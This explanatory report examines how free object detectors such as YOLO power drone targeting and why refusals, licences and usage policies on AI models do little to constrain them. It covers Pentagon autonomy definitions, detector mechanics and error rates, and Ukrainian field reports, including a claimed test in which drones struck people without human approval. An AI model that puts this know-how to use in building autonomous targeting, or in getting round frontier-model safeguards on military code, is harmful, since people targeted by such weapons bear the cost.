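# Open-weight vision models on drones and the limits of model-level controls on targeting

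## The parts of a drone targeting system and where AI models fit

A small drone can carry a camera, a computer about the size of a credit card, and a vision model, which is a program trained on example pictures to recognise what is in new ones. Hobbyists' camera drones use this combination to follow a cyclist along a trail, and armed forces use it to find and follow targets. Many of these vision models are free to download. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and some of the companies that make them restrict their military use and train the models to refuse certain requests. What can a restriction on a frontier model prevent if the model that recognises a target is a free file on a cheap computer?

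The phrase "AI targeting" covers several jobs that different software or different people perform. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats recognition, tracking and navigation as separate functions. The Ukrainian firms it describes also build them as separate modules that fit many kinds of vehicle.

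### The functions of a targeting system

A civilian example shows the steps. A mountain rescue team sends up a drone to find a missing hiker and land beside them with a radio. Navigation means determining the drone's position and flying it to the search area. Detection means finding something in the image that stands out from the hillside and marking its location. Classification labels it as a person, sheep or boulder. Tracking follows the same object from one video frame to the next while the drone and the object both move.

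If the camera shows two people, someone or some rule in the software has to choose which one to approach. In a weapon, this step is the choice of target. Terminal guidance is automatic steering towards the chosen target in the last part of the flight. The final step is permission to act, which means permission to land for the rescue drone and the decision to strike for a weapon.

| Function | Does it need machine learning? | Who usually performs it on an armed drone? |
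|---|---|---|
| Navigation | No, though learned vision helps where satellite positioning fails | A pilot over a radio link, or an autopilot |
| Detection | In practice yes, for camera images of cluttered ground | A person watching the video, sometimes with software marking candidates |
| Classification | In practice yes, for the same images | A person, sometimes with software suggesting a label |
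| Tracking | No, though learned trackers cope better when something hides the object | A pilot by eye, or software after a person has marked the object |
| Choice of target | No | A person |
| Terminal guidance | No | A pilot by hand, or software |
| Decision to strike | No | A person |

In machine learning, a program derives its behaviour from examples instead of rules written by a programmer. Detection and classification depend on it because nobody has managed to write good rules for them. A car seen from above looks different in shade, in snow, under a tree or half out of the frame, and a programmer couldn't write rules for every case. One program, called an object detector, normally does both jobs. It takes in an image and returns a set of boxes, each with a class label (such as "car") and a confidence score.

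The other functions are simpler than modern AI or predate it. Satellite positioning and motion sensors have long guided aircraft without machine learning. A basic tracker takes the part of the image around an object and searches the next frame for the best match. Homing missiles steered themselves towards a heat source or radar echo decades before anyone trained a large neural network.

Choosing the target and deciding to act need the least technology of all. A programmer could have the rescue drone approach whichever figure the detector labels "person" with the highest score, and no learning would enter at that step. Whether a person or a rule makes the choice therefore depends on how people design and use the system, and very little on how capable the vision model is. (Choosing well is another matter. A rule of that kind has no means of telling the missing hiker from a member of the search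 party.)

People still do most of this work. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, published in mid-2026, describes a typical strike mission in Ukraine as involving a pilot for each drone, an operator watching the sensor feeds, an engineer preparing the payload, and a commander who decides whether to engage. Most of these drones need a continuous radio link to their operators, which jamming or terrain can cut. This is the main reason armies want software to take over some functions, above all in the last stretch of the flight, when a low-flying drone is most likely to lose its signal. Automatic target recognition and navigation aids are already routine there, but people still decide whether to engage, with a few reported exceptions on the Russian side.

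### What makes a weapon autonomous

US Defense Department policy distinguishes autonomous weapons from others by who selects the target. *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further ...". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the 2012 version of the directive said "human operator" and that the 2023 version drops "human" but keeps the meaning by defining an operator as a person in its glossary. A weapon that needs no further input to pick a target and attack it is autonomous even if a soldier can watch it and press a stop button.

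A semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, its software may acquire, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones, time the shot, and provide terminal guidance. The weapon still counts as semi-autonomous as long as the operator keeps control over which individual targets or specific groups it engages.

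Under the directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a type of tank does not. This distinction matters for any weapon built around an object detector, because the detector's labels name types. Two drones with the same camera, computer and vision model can therefore be classified differently depending on how they are used. If the operator marks a single vehicle on the screen, and the software follows that vehicle and steers towards it even after the radio link drops, this is terminal guidance after a human choice, and the weapon is semi-autonomous. If the operator instead sends the drone to an area to attack any vehicle of a given type that it finds there, the weapon is autonomous.

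Some homing munitions are close to the boundary because they lock on to a target only after launch, when no operator is looking through the seeker. The directive still classes them as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics and procedures maximize the chance that, when the seeker switches on, the only objects in view are ones the operator had selected. The classification therefore depends on how people use the weapon, so inspecting the hardware would not be enough to determine it.

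Under the U.S. Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, a weapon's category determines how much review it gets. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and from a slightly different group of three before they are fielded. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from that review, as are some supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming objects. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The directive does not cover unarmed platforms, so a reconnaissance drone falls outside it even if it carries the same detector as an armed drone. It also does not bind anyone outside the department, such as another country's army or an armed group.

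The directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a person to approve each shot, though readers often think it does one or the other. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* made this point about the 2012 version, which never uses the phrase "human in the loop". The 2023 text requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the appropriate level can vary by weapon.

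That text may soon change. On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The deadline passed in early September, but the government had published no new version by late that month, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua that draws on the Washington Post.

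Other countries don't have to use the American definitions. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, reports that international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons and that the American categories depend on the operator's role, not on how sophisticated the technology is. Ukraine has no formal definition, and people there often call any unmanned vehicle "autonomous". A July 2026 article in Just Security, an online forum on law and security policy, criticizes writers for routinely confusing semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous systems, and calls for tighter definitions within the existing directive.

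CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes a larger change, extending the definition to command software that fuses sensor feeds and assigns targets to many drones at once. Such software could select and engage targets, as the directive uses those terms, without being part of any munition. The proposal matters for AI companies because command software can run large models in a data centre, while a small drone's onboard computer can run only small ones.

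### Kinds of model and where they run

A trained model is a file of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a description of how to combine them with an input to get an output. Training adjusts the numbers until the outputs are good. What others can do with the file depends on who holds it.

Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters of an open-weight model. A hosted model stays on its provider's servers, and customers use an account to send it questions or pictures and get answers back. The provider can see these requests, block some of them and close accounts. The developer of an open-weight model cannot see users' requests, because the model runs on the users' own machines.

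"Frontier" describes a model's capability, not how people access it, though frontier models are usually hosted. Open-weight models vary in size. Some are large general-purpose systems, the best of which come from China, according to *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, a study by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Others are object detectors small enough to run on a phone. A vision-language model falls between a detector and a chatbot, taking images and text and answering in text. Asked about a photograph of a flooded street, it might reply that two people are standing on the roof of the blue car. A detector would return boxes labelled "person" and "car", with no information about the flood or the roof.

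An edge computer is a small computer that is carried on the device itself and works without a network link. A doorbell camera, for example, can use one to recognise a familiar face without sending video anywhere. GovAI reports that the most widely fielded edge chips on drones are the Jetson series from the American company Nvidia, and that developers in China and Russia also use them.

A small drone has limited carrying capacity, electrical power and memory, and a more capable model needs more of each. Drone makers can put a small model on board, which still works when the radio link fails but handles a narrower range of tasks. They can also connect the drone to a large model elsewhere, but the drone loses access to that model if an enemy jams the link. GovAI expects armed forces to combine the two approaches.

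Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new examples to change what it does. A fruit grower might take a free detector that recognizes a few dozen everyday objects, train it on a few hundred labelled photographs of apples, and get a model that separates ripe fruit from unripe. This takes far less data and computing than training from nothing, because the model can already pick out edges, textures and shapes. It requires either the model's weights or a provider willing to run the extra training on its own servers. CSIS found that Ukrainian developers rely heavily on open-source software and existing vision models, and prefer small models trained on small datasets because they can retrain them quickly as conditions change. Developers of military drones cannot do the same with the leading American frontier models, whose makers keep the weights private.

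### Controls on models, and marginal risk

Model-level controls are restrictions placed on a model or on access to it. The main ones are these:

- A refusal is a model's trained declining of a request, as when a chatbot answers that it will not help to design a weapon.
- A usage policy is a provider's list of what customers may and may not do with a model, which the provider can enforce by monitoring requests and closing accounts.
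- Access limits restrict who can open an account or reach a particular capability, for instance through identity checks or a programme for vetted customers.
- A licence sets legal terms for people who download a model, and may forbid some uses.
- Withholding the weights means that the developer never releases the file, so outsiders can use the model only on the developer's terms.
- Built-in safeguards are technical measures in a model, such as leaving dangerous material out of its training data, that should make harmful uses fail even when the user wants them to succeed.

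Export rules on chips and the Pentagon's reviews of new weapons also restrict what people can build, but they act on hardware and institutions rather than on models.

Usage restrictions can conflict with what a government wants to buy. In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic rejected changes to a Pentagon contract that would have removed safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded with what Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls unprecedented coercive action against a prominent American technology firm. That dispute involved a hosted model and a known customer under contract, whereas someone who downloads a detector anonymously has no comparable relationship with the people who trained it.

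Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do without it. For drones, the starting point includes free detectors, cheap edge computers and tracking methods that predate both. A frontier model could add to that as part of the system, interpreting images on board or over a radio link. It could also help during development by writing and correcting the code that joins the free parts together, in which case the drone itself need not contain any trace of the model. GovAI treats both routes as real possibilities, and reports that the safeguards on frontier models already hinder drone developers who want to use them for military code.

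## How a small object detector works and why it has nothing to refuse

Many of the free detectors belong to a family called YOLO, short for "You Only Look Once". Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026) call it the most widely deployed family of real-time detectors in industry in *Ultralytics YOLO26*. They work for the company that publishes the current version, so they have an interest in saying so, but other firms do rely on YOLO. The chipmaker Intel uses an unmodified YOLO model in its vision software for drones.

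### From pixels to boxes

A digital photograph is a grid of numbers. YOLO26, the current release, normally takes images of 640 by 640 pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue, or about 1.2 million in all. The detector is a long, fixed series of multiplications and additions that turns these numbers into a list of boxes.

The first stage extracts features. A filter, which is a small grid of weights, slides across the image and produces a high number wherever the pixels match its pattern. Filters in the early layers respond to edges and patches of colour, and later layers combine those responses into larger patterns such as a wheel or a windscreen. These patterns come from training rather than from a designer. During training, a program compares the detector's boxes with boxes people have drawn by hand and adjusts the weights to shrink the difference. *A Review of Vision-based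 Vehicle Detection for UAV-based Traffic Monitoring* (Ye and Kyrkou, 2026) describes three parts that modern detectors share: a backbone that extracts the features, a neck that combines fine and coarse features so the model can find small and large objects, and a head that produces boxes and class scores.

The head starts with far more boxes than there are objects in the image. YOLO26 reduces the image to three grids, whose cells cover squares 8, 16 and 32 pixels wide. For a 640-by-640-pixel image, the grids measure 80 by 80, 40 by 40 and 20 by 20. Each of the 8,400 cells yields one candidate box, with four numbers for its position and size, plus a score for every class. The standard version has 80 classes because its makers trained it on COCO, a large public collection of labelled everyday photographs, so each candidate has 84 numbers. Most candidates lie on road, grass or sky and have scores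 close to zero.

Software then discards every candidate whose best score is below a confidence threshold, which the user sets. The online demonstration by Ultralytics, the company behind YOLO26, starts at 0.25, while Intel's *AI Model — YOLO11s*, the documentation for its drone software, gives a default of 0.4. A lower threshold keeps more real objects but also more false detections.

Several neighbouring cells often produce a box for the same car. The software usually removes these duplicates with non-maximum suppression. It keeps the box with the highest score, deletes other boxes of the same class that overlap it too much, and repeats this with the next-highest remaining box. YOLO26 also has a second head, trained to give one box per object, which makes this step unnecessary. This head returns at most 300 boxes per image, each with four coordinates, a score and a class number. Jocher and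 colleagues found that skipping duplicate removal lowers accuracy by 0.6 to 0.8 points, and the version with duplicate removal is now the default in the company's documentation.

To say how much two boxes overlap, researchers use intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = area of overlap / combined area of the two boxes

The combined area counts the overlap only once. Suppose a person has drawn a box 100 pixels wide and 60 high around a van, and the detector returns a box of the same size that is 20 pixels too far right and 10 pixels too low. The overlap is 80 × 50 = 4,000 square pixels. Each box covers 6,000, so the combined area is 6,000 + 6,000 − 4,000 = 8,000, and the IoU is 4,000 / 8,000 = 0.5. IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes.

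### Precision, recall and mean average precision

To test a detector, researchers run it on labelled images left out of its training data. They count a detection as correct if the class is right and the IoU with the hand-drawn box reaches a set minimum, often 0.5, which the van detection above would narrowly meet.

Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. If a street has ten vans and the detector returns eight boxes labelled "van", six of them correct, its precision is 75% and its recall is 60%.

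Lowering the confidence threshold raises recall or leaves it unchanged, and usually lowers precision, so a single pair of precision and recall figures depends on the threshold as well as the model. Average precision avoids this problem. Researchers move the threshold through its whole range, plot precision against recall, and measure the area under the curve. Mean average precision, or mAP, is the average of that area over all classes.

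COCO's main score is stricter because it repeats the calculation at ten IoU limits, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, and averages the results. The van detection would count as correct at the first limit and wrong at the other nine. When a detector scores 50% mAP on COCO, much of the shortfall can therefore come from boxes that are in roughly the right place, so the score doesn't mean that the detector misses half the objects in front of it.

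A detector with a high mean average precision (mAP) can still miss a fair number of objects, because mAP covers every confidence threshold and anyone who uses the detector has to choose one. In *Vision-based UAV Detection Models for Small-Edge Devices*, Yurchuk and Semenchenko trained several detectors to find drones in pictures of the sky. One of them, a YOLO model with about 26 million parameters, reached 96.4% mAP at an IoU limit of 0.5, but their count of its errors shows 83.6% correct detections, 13.9% missed drones and 2.5% false alarms.

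### The YOLO family

Before YOLO, a leading method called R-CNN picked out about 2,000 regions of an image that might contain something and ran a classifier on each, which took more than 40 seconds per image. *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) replaced this with one network that processed the image once. The network divided the image into a 7 by 7 grid and predicted two boxes for each cell, for 98 candidates. Each box's confidence was defined as the probability that it contained an object multiplied by its overlap (IoU) with the true box. The box's final score for a class, such as "dog", was its confidence multiplied by the probability of that class.

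The first YOLO processed 45 frames a second on a desktop graphics card and scored 63.4% mAP on PASCAL VOC, an older benchmark with 20 classes and an IoU threshold of 0.5. A smaller version processed 155 frames a second and scored 52.7%. Both were less accurate than the best slow detectors of the time but fast enough for live video.

Joseph Redmon later left the field over concerns about its uses, and other groups kept developing YOLO models. *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (2025) traces the company's series from YOLOv5 in 2020 to YOLO26 in September 2025. The table compares YOLO26 with YOLOv8, an earlier release in the series, using Ultralytics's published figures. Accuracy is the strict COCO score, and the times are for YOLO26 on an Nvidia T4, a data-centre graphics processor, and on an ordinary server processor.

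| Size | YOLOv8: parameters | YOLOv8: accuracy | YOLO26: parameters | YOLO26: accuracy | Time per image, T4 | Time per image, ordinary processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 3.2 million | 37.3% | 2.4 million | 40.9% | 1.7 ms | 38.9 ms |
| Small | 11.2 million | 44.9% | 9.5 million | 48.6% | 2.5 ms | 87.2 ms |
| Medium | 25.9 million | 50.2% | 20.4 million | 53.1% | 4.7 ms | 220.0 ms |
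| Large | 43.7 million | 52.9% | 24.8 million | 55.0% | 6.2 ms | 286.2 ms |
| Extra large | 68.2 million | 53.9% | 55.7 million | 57.5% | 11.8 ms | 525.8 ms |

The medium YOLO26 is slightly more accurate than the large YOLOv8 with less than half the parameters. Such progress comes in small steps. Jocher and colleagues made a series of design and training changes to turn the small version of the preceding model, YOLO11, into the small YOLO26. Together the changes raised accuracy from 47.0% to 48.6%, and none added more than 0.6 points.

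A successor, YOLO27, is planned, but Ultralytics had still not released its weights in late November 2026. Roboflow, which makes a competing detector, lists preliminary scores in its blog post *What Is YOLO27?*, ranging from 42.3% with 3.0 million parameters to 60.4% with 72.3 million.

COCO photographs mostly show objects from the side and fairly close up. VisDrone, the usual test for aerial images, was collected by researchers flying ordinary camera drones over 14 Chinese cities. *Detection and Tracking Meet Drones Challenge* (2020) describes 10,209 still images and 263 video clips in varied weather and light. The detection task has ten classes, including pedestrians, cars, vans, trucks and buses.

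Scores on VisDrone are much lower. In *uav-traffic-vision*, a developer publishing as betty0 trained the small YOLO26 on these images and measured 22.2% by the strict method, less than half the same design's score on COCO. Designs meant for aerial pictures do somewhat better. *HDMamba-YOLO* (2026) reports 25.7% for a detector with 10.0 million parameters, and *DroneScan-YOLO* (2026) reports 35.6% for a modified small YOLOv8 that runs at 96.7 frames a second. At the looser IoU limit of 0.5, the modified model scored 16.6 points higher than the standard one, but the paper estimates that only 3 to 5 of those points came from the new design and the rest from processing the images at a higher resolution.

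### Size and speed

A detector with 10 million parameters, each stored in 2 bytes, takes up 20 megabytes, about as much as a few phone photos. A model with a trillion parameters needs 2,000 gigabytes at the same precision. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, it needs 500 gigabytes, which is 25,000 times as much as the detector and more memory than any computer a small drone can carry.

Speed is a tighter constraint than storage. Video at 30 frames a second leaves the computer 33 milliseconds to read each frame, run the detector and pass on the result. On the T4, even the extra-large YOLO26 needs only 11.8 milliseconds. On the ordinary processor, the nano version takes 38.9 milliseconds, just over the limit, and the small version manages about 11 frames a second. This is why edge computers for video usually include a graphics processor or another chip built to do many multiplications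 at once. T4 timings are also a poor guide to the speed of a particular edge computer, since small boards differ widely in speed and power use. Some very light designs need little speed or power, and Ye and Kyrkou cite one that processes drone video in real time on less than 4 watts.

A drone that follows a cyclist doesn't need to run its detector on every frame. At 9 metres a second the cyclist moves 30 centimetres between frames, and a basic tracker can follow the cyclist for a few frames between detections.

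The small YOLO26 model performs about 20.7 billion arithmetic operations per image, or roughly 2,000 per parameter, because each filter repeats its calculation at thousands of positions. The work therefore grows with the number of pixels. Enlarging the image from 640 to 1,024 pixels on each side multiplies the pixel count, and roughly the work, by 2.56, while the model file stays the same size.

Using lower-precision numbers reduces the memory and computation a model needs. Programs commonly store each parameter in 32 bits, or 4 bytes, during training. Rounding to 16 bits halves the file size, and rounding to 8 bits cuts it to a quarter. The chip then has less data to move, which often takes more time and energy than the arithmetic. Circuits that multiply lower-precision numbers are also smaller, so a chip can contain more of them. The loss of accuracy is usually slight at 16 bits, because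 each output is a sum of many products and the rounding errors partly cancel out. At 8 bits and below, engineers have to check the effects of rounding more carefully. Intel uses 16-bit numbers for the YOLO model in its drone software.

### Why refusal has no foothold

A chatbot learns to refuse from many examples of requests it should decline. This works only if the input gives some indication of what the user wants and the output can express a refusal.

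A detector such as YOLO26 takes pixel values as input and outputs a list of boxes. Neither the pixels nor the user's settings, such as the image size, the confidence threshold and the overlap limit for duplicates, contain information about the user's purpose. If the list is empty, the software that receives it cannot tell whether the detector withheld an answer or the road was empty.

Suppose a traffic engineer wants to count the trucks that cross a bridge each morning, and a military drone crew wants to find trucks to attack on the same bridge. Both could feed the same video frame to the same detector. The detector is a mathematical function of the image, so both would get the same boxes around the trucks. Training can't make it work for the engineer but not the crew, because the input is the same. The difference comes later, in how software and people use the boxes. The engineer's program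 adds one to a count, while the crew's program might mark the truck on an operator's screen.

The classes don't encode a purpose either. "Truck" means whatever the people who labelled the training images called a truck. COCO, VisDrone and the datasets used for self-driving cars all have the class. betty0 trained a model on VisDrone to count traffic, and its "truck" boxes would be the same if someone used them for another task.

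Removing dangerous classes instead would do little, because COCO has no class for tanks, and its "person", "car" and "truck" classes are enough to pick out many of the things that people attack. A detector trained to ignore tanks would also fail a museum cataloguing its collection or a charity mapping abandoned vehicles in a former war zone, because it would respond to the object's appearance and not to the user's aim. Anyone who has the weights can also add a class by fine-tuning the model on labelled pictures. This is routine. Intel's instructions for using a custom model are to copy its files into a folder, change the file path in the software, and check that the confidence threshold still suits it.

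Some newer detectors let the user type a category instead of relying on a fixed list, but a phrase like "white van" gives no more information about the user's purpose than a class label does.

A company can still deny customers access to a model it hosts. Ultralytics, for example, could cut off a customer of its hosted version if it objected to their work, but the customer could download the same weights for free.

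### Where the errors come from

A detector learns from examples, and it does worst on things that were rare or absent among them. Redmon and colleagues noted in 2015 that their model struggled with familiar objects in new or unusual shapes and arrangements. *Computing on the Fly* (Butler, Stewart and colleagues, 2026), a report on civilian drones for the US computing research community, warns that a neural network may stay within its limits throughout training and then break them in a new situation. Even a large dataset can have relatively few examples of some objects. The VisDrone training images contain 144,900 cars but only 3,200 awning-tricycles (covered three-wheeled vehicles), and betty0 tells users to expect more misses on the rarer types.

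Small objects are hard to detect because they cover so few pixels. If a traffic drone's image spans 200 metres of road and the software shrinks it to 640 pixels wide, each metre takes up 3.2 pixels. A car 4.5 metres long is then about 14 pixels long, and a pedestrian seen from above is less than 2 pixels across. The finest grid in YOLO26 has cells 8 pixels wide, so the pedestrian fills a fraction of one cell. According to *LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head* (2026), 54% of the labelled objects in VisDrone are smaller than 32 by 32 pixels, and 22% are smaller than 16 by 16.

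A given position error also lowers IoU more for a small box than for a large one. If a box 100 pixels square is off by 4 pixels both horizontally and vertically, its IoU with the true box is 0.85. The same error with a box 12 pixels square gives an IoU of 0.29, which counts as a miss at any of the usual thresholds.

Older YOLO versions also could not learn from some very small objects. In training, they learned about an object from the grid points inside its box, and a very small box could contain none. Jocher and colleagues correct this by treating any side shorter than 8 pixels as 16 pixels long when they match boxes to grid points. In their test, the change raised accuracy on small objects only from 29.0% to 29.6%, while accuracy on large objects was about 64%.

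Higher resolution helps more. In tests by betty0, the small YOLO26 scored 7.5% on objects less than 16 pixels across at the standard resolution and 11.9% at 1,024 pixels. Cutting each picture into overlapping tiles and running the detector on each one raised the score to 13.4%, but required several runs per picture. On large objects, the model scored 48.0% at the standard resolution without tiling.

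Bad weather and darkness change the pixels of familiar objects. Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, found that blur, snow and other damage to the image could cut standard detectors to between 30% and 60% of their normal performance. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five newer detectors on 12,424 pictures of American streets on clear days, then tested them on street scenes in real fog, rain and snow, and at night. Accuracy fell by as much as 62.9% at night, the worst case, which is enough to take a detector from 60% to about 22%.

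Detection worsened most for buses and least for cars in that study. The training set contained 139,549 cars and only 2,732 buses, which may be part of the reason. The figures for buses are also unreliable because the fog pictures contained only 23 of them. The clear and bad-weather pictures came from two different datasets, so some of the drop may be due to different cameras and streets. Even so, it is hard to doubt that detection was worse in bad weather, which agrees with the earlier result.

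These losses are partly avoidable. Michaelis and colleagues made their detectors considerably more robust by redrawing the training images in different artistic styles, so that the models relied less on surface texture. Developers can also add pictures taken in fog or at night, if they have them.

Errors do less harm if the confidence score falls when the detector becomes less reliable. A well-calibrated detector is right about 90% of the time when it gives a score of 0.9. Mahin and colleagues measured the gap between the scores and how often the detectors were right, and found it smallest in the YOLO models. When the gap widens, a threshold that someone chose using images taken in sunny weather no longer gives the same share of false alarms.

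The last common cause is objects that look like the target. The false alarms that Yurchuk and Semenchenko recorded came mainly from birds, antennas, wires and cluttered backgrounds. Software can require several detections in a row, which discards a box that appears in only one frame because of noise. But an antenna looks the same in every frame, so the false alarm it causes can persist and pass that test.

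### Rare objects and false alarms

Even a good detector can be wrong in most of its detections if the object it is looking for is rare. Suppose a city wants to find its fire engines in drone footage that shows 10 fire engines and 1,000 other vehicles. A detector with 90% recall finds 9 of the fire engines. If it also mislabels 2% of the other vehicles as fire engines, it adds 20 false detections. Of its 29 detections, 9 are correct, so its precision is 31%.

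If the footage contained 100 fire engines among the same 1,000 other vehicles, the same detector would find 90 of them and still raise 20 false alarms, for a precision of 82%. The difference in precision comes entirely from the mix of vehicles. A precision figure from a test set full of fire engines is therefore a poor guide to how the detector will perform on an ordinary street. The drone detector above raised few false alarms for every drone it found, but its makers had gathered their pictures to show drones, and most of the sky contains none.

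The city could raise the confidence threshold. Suppose that lowers recall to 70% and the false-alarm rate to 0.2%. The detector then finds 7 fire engines and returns 2 false detections. Precision rises to 78%, but the detector misses 3 fire engines instead of 1. Which setting is better depends on how harmful misses and false alarms are, which a person has to judge.

It also depends on whether a person checks the results. A clerk who checks the 29 detections doesn't have to look at the other 981 vehicles, and can discard the 20 mistakes in a minute or two. If software acted on each detection without that check, it would act on the wrong vehicle about two times out of three.

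## What has been found in drones used in combat and tests

Investigators rarely get to examine the vision model inside a military drone. A drone that explodes leaves little behind, makers seldom disclose which model they started from, and many encrypt their software. CSIS reported in March 2025 that an enemy can copy a captured Ukrainian drone's hardware within weeks but needs much longer to reproduce its encrypted programs. Much of the public evidence therefore consists of recovered edge computers and companies' descriptions of their own products. The Russian V2U is the only drone discussed here for which a public report names the open-weight model on board.

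### Ukrainian modules built from free parts

CSIS's findings on Ukraine come from dozens of interviews with military officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. The interviews support the general claim that Ukrainian developers adapt free vision models into small specialised ones, but CSIS does not name the model used in any particular product. According to CSIS, developers keep their models narrow for accuracy. A Defence Ministry team called Avengers, which builds software to analyse drone footage, found that several small models, each trained for one kind of footage, could be much more accurate than a single model for everything.

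The Ukrainian company ZIR System sells a module about the size of a bar of soap that contains a camera, a computer and a trained model. According to the company, the module recognises infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, artillery, air defence systems and tanks, and can lock on to them from 1 km away. The company trained the model on open-source data, but it could have done so with or without starting from an open-weight model. Free detectors already recognise several of the same classes, such as people, cars and trucks.

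With other modules, the pilot recognises and chooses the target, and the software provides terminal guidance. The Fourth Law, another Ukrainian company, makes one that costs $50 to $100. In a demonstration for CSIS, the pilot picked out a moving truck on the screen and flipped a switch, and the software followed the truck and steered the drone towards it. Manufacturers told CSIS that a similar system, VGI-9, was among the most widely used.

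Some of the technology came from civilian products. The American company Skydio developed object tracking in 2014 so that consumer drones could film athletes, and later adapted it for the reconnaissance drones it sends to Ukraine. Vector, a reconnaissance drone from the German company Quantum Systems, carries Nvidia's Jetson Orin edge computer. When CSIS described Vector, it was already in service, but the company was still developing its target recognition software. The presence of a Jetson therefore doesn't prove that a drone can recognise targets.

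In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million it produced that year. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons* reports more than 70 different AI and computer vision systems in use for strikes in 2026, and more than 200 companies producing AI-enabled drones. These are official claims, and the count of systems combines navigation aids, object recognition and terminal guidance, so it is not a count of autonomous weapons. The ministry says that a human operator still makes the final decision on which target to attack.

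### How much terminal guidance helps

CSIS reports that what it calls autonomous navigation, which here mostly means guidance on the final approach, raises the success rate of strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%.

The evidence for these figures is interviews. CSIS says that several people from different military organisations and companies confirmed them, but it gives no count of missions and does not compare similar crews attacking similar targets with and without the software. Some of the companies interviewed sell these systems, and commanders may give the better drones to better crews or save them for easier targets. "Success" is also loosely defined, since Ukrainian forces expect these drones to hit within a "reasonable radius" rather than at a precise point.

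The figures are also not fully consistent. CSIS says the software makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed. That is right if the starting rate is close to 20%, but a rise from 10% to 70% would be sevenfold. In the same paper, front-line operators put the usual success rate at 10–15% for small, cheap drones and 30–50% for highly skilled pilots. Software that succeeds 70–80% of the time would succeed roughly 1.4 to 2.7 times as often as a highly skilled pilot.

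CSIS adds that crews can often achieve their aim with one or two drones instead of eight or nine. These numbers are close to what the success rates already imply, so they provide little separate confirmation. At a 12% success rate, a crew needs about eight drones on average for one hit, and at 75% it needs between one and two.

Even so, a large gain is plausible. Jammers often protect only the area close to a vehicle, so software that can finish the approach without a signal removes a common cause of failure. The pilot also needs less skill, and CSIS reports that people can learn to use the automatic functions in a day or less.

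The gain comes from tracking and steering after a person has chosen the target, and neither function requires a learned model. Restrictions on AI models therefore do little to limit the largest reported improvement.

In 2026, Ukraine's Defence Ministry and Brave1, a government defence technology organisation, tested guidance modules from seven companies. The news site LB.ua (2026) reports that each drone had to fly 2 km, find a moving ground target by itself from more than 500 metres away, and hit it after the pilot had let go of the controls. Each team had up to three attempts and needed two hits to pass. Six of the seven passed, and the organisers recommended their modules for purchase.

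A trial under one scenario with a fixed pass mark is better evidence than a sales demonstration, but three attempts are still weak evidence about any single product. A module that hits half the time would have an even chance of passing such a test. The combined results for all seven companies suggest that most of the modules hit more than half the time, at least on a test range.

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence also says in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones with AI* that successful strikes with AI guidance have increased tenfold since the start of the year. Without the starting number, the rise could be from dozens to hundreds or from thousands to tens of thousands. The figure counts only successes, so it may reflect wider use rather than better performance.

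### Ukrainian tests of drones that choose their own targets

In June 2026 the Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist about a test of drones in a setting he called "Terminator mode". Ten drones reportedly cut their radio links, searched for targets with onboard software, and attacked without anyone approving the strikes. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near the town of Chasiv Yar in mid-2024.

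Nobody appears to have watched the drones select their targets. According to Tom's Hardware, pilots later flew other drones over the area, and the developers concluded from those flights that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck". This is one developer's account, and the Ukrainian government has not confirmed it. The published accounts do not name a vision model or an edge computer.

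The account also suggests that the software had a fairly easy task. According to the summary in *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (Oxford Internet Institute, 2026), the drones were set to destroy anything in a given area. If so, people made the most important distinction in advance by deciding that everyone in that area was a legitimate target. A detector used this way has to find people and vehicles, but it doesn't have to tell soldiers from civilians.

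If the account is accurate, it contradicts CSIS's March 2025 statement that autonomy was "not yet present" on the battlefield in Ukraine. CSIS may not have known about the test, which became public only a year later. CSIS also defines autonomy more strictly than the Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon. It requires a system to be able to pursue goals in complex and unpredictable surroundings with little or no supervision. Ten drones attacking whatever they find in a marked area might meet the Pentagon's definition but not CSIS's.

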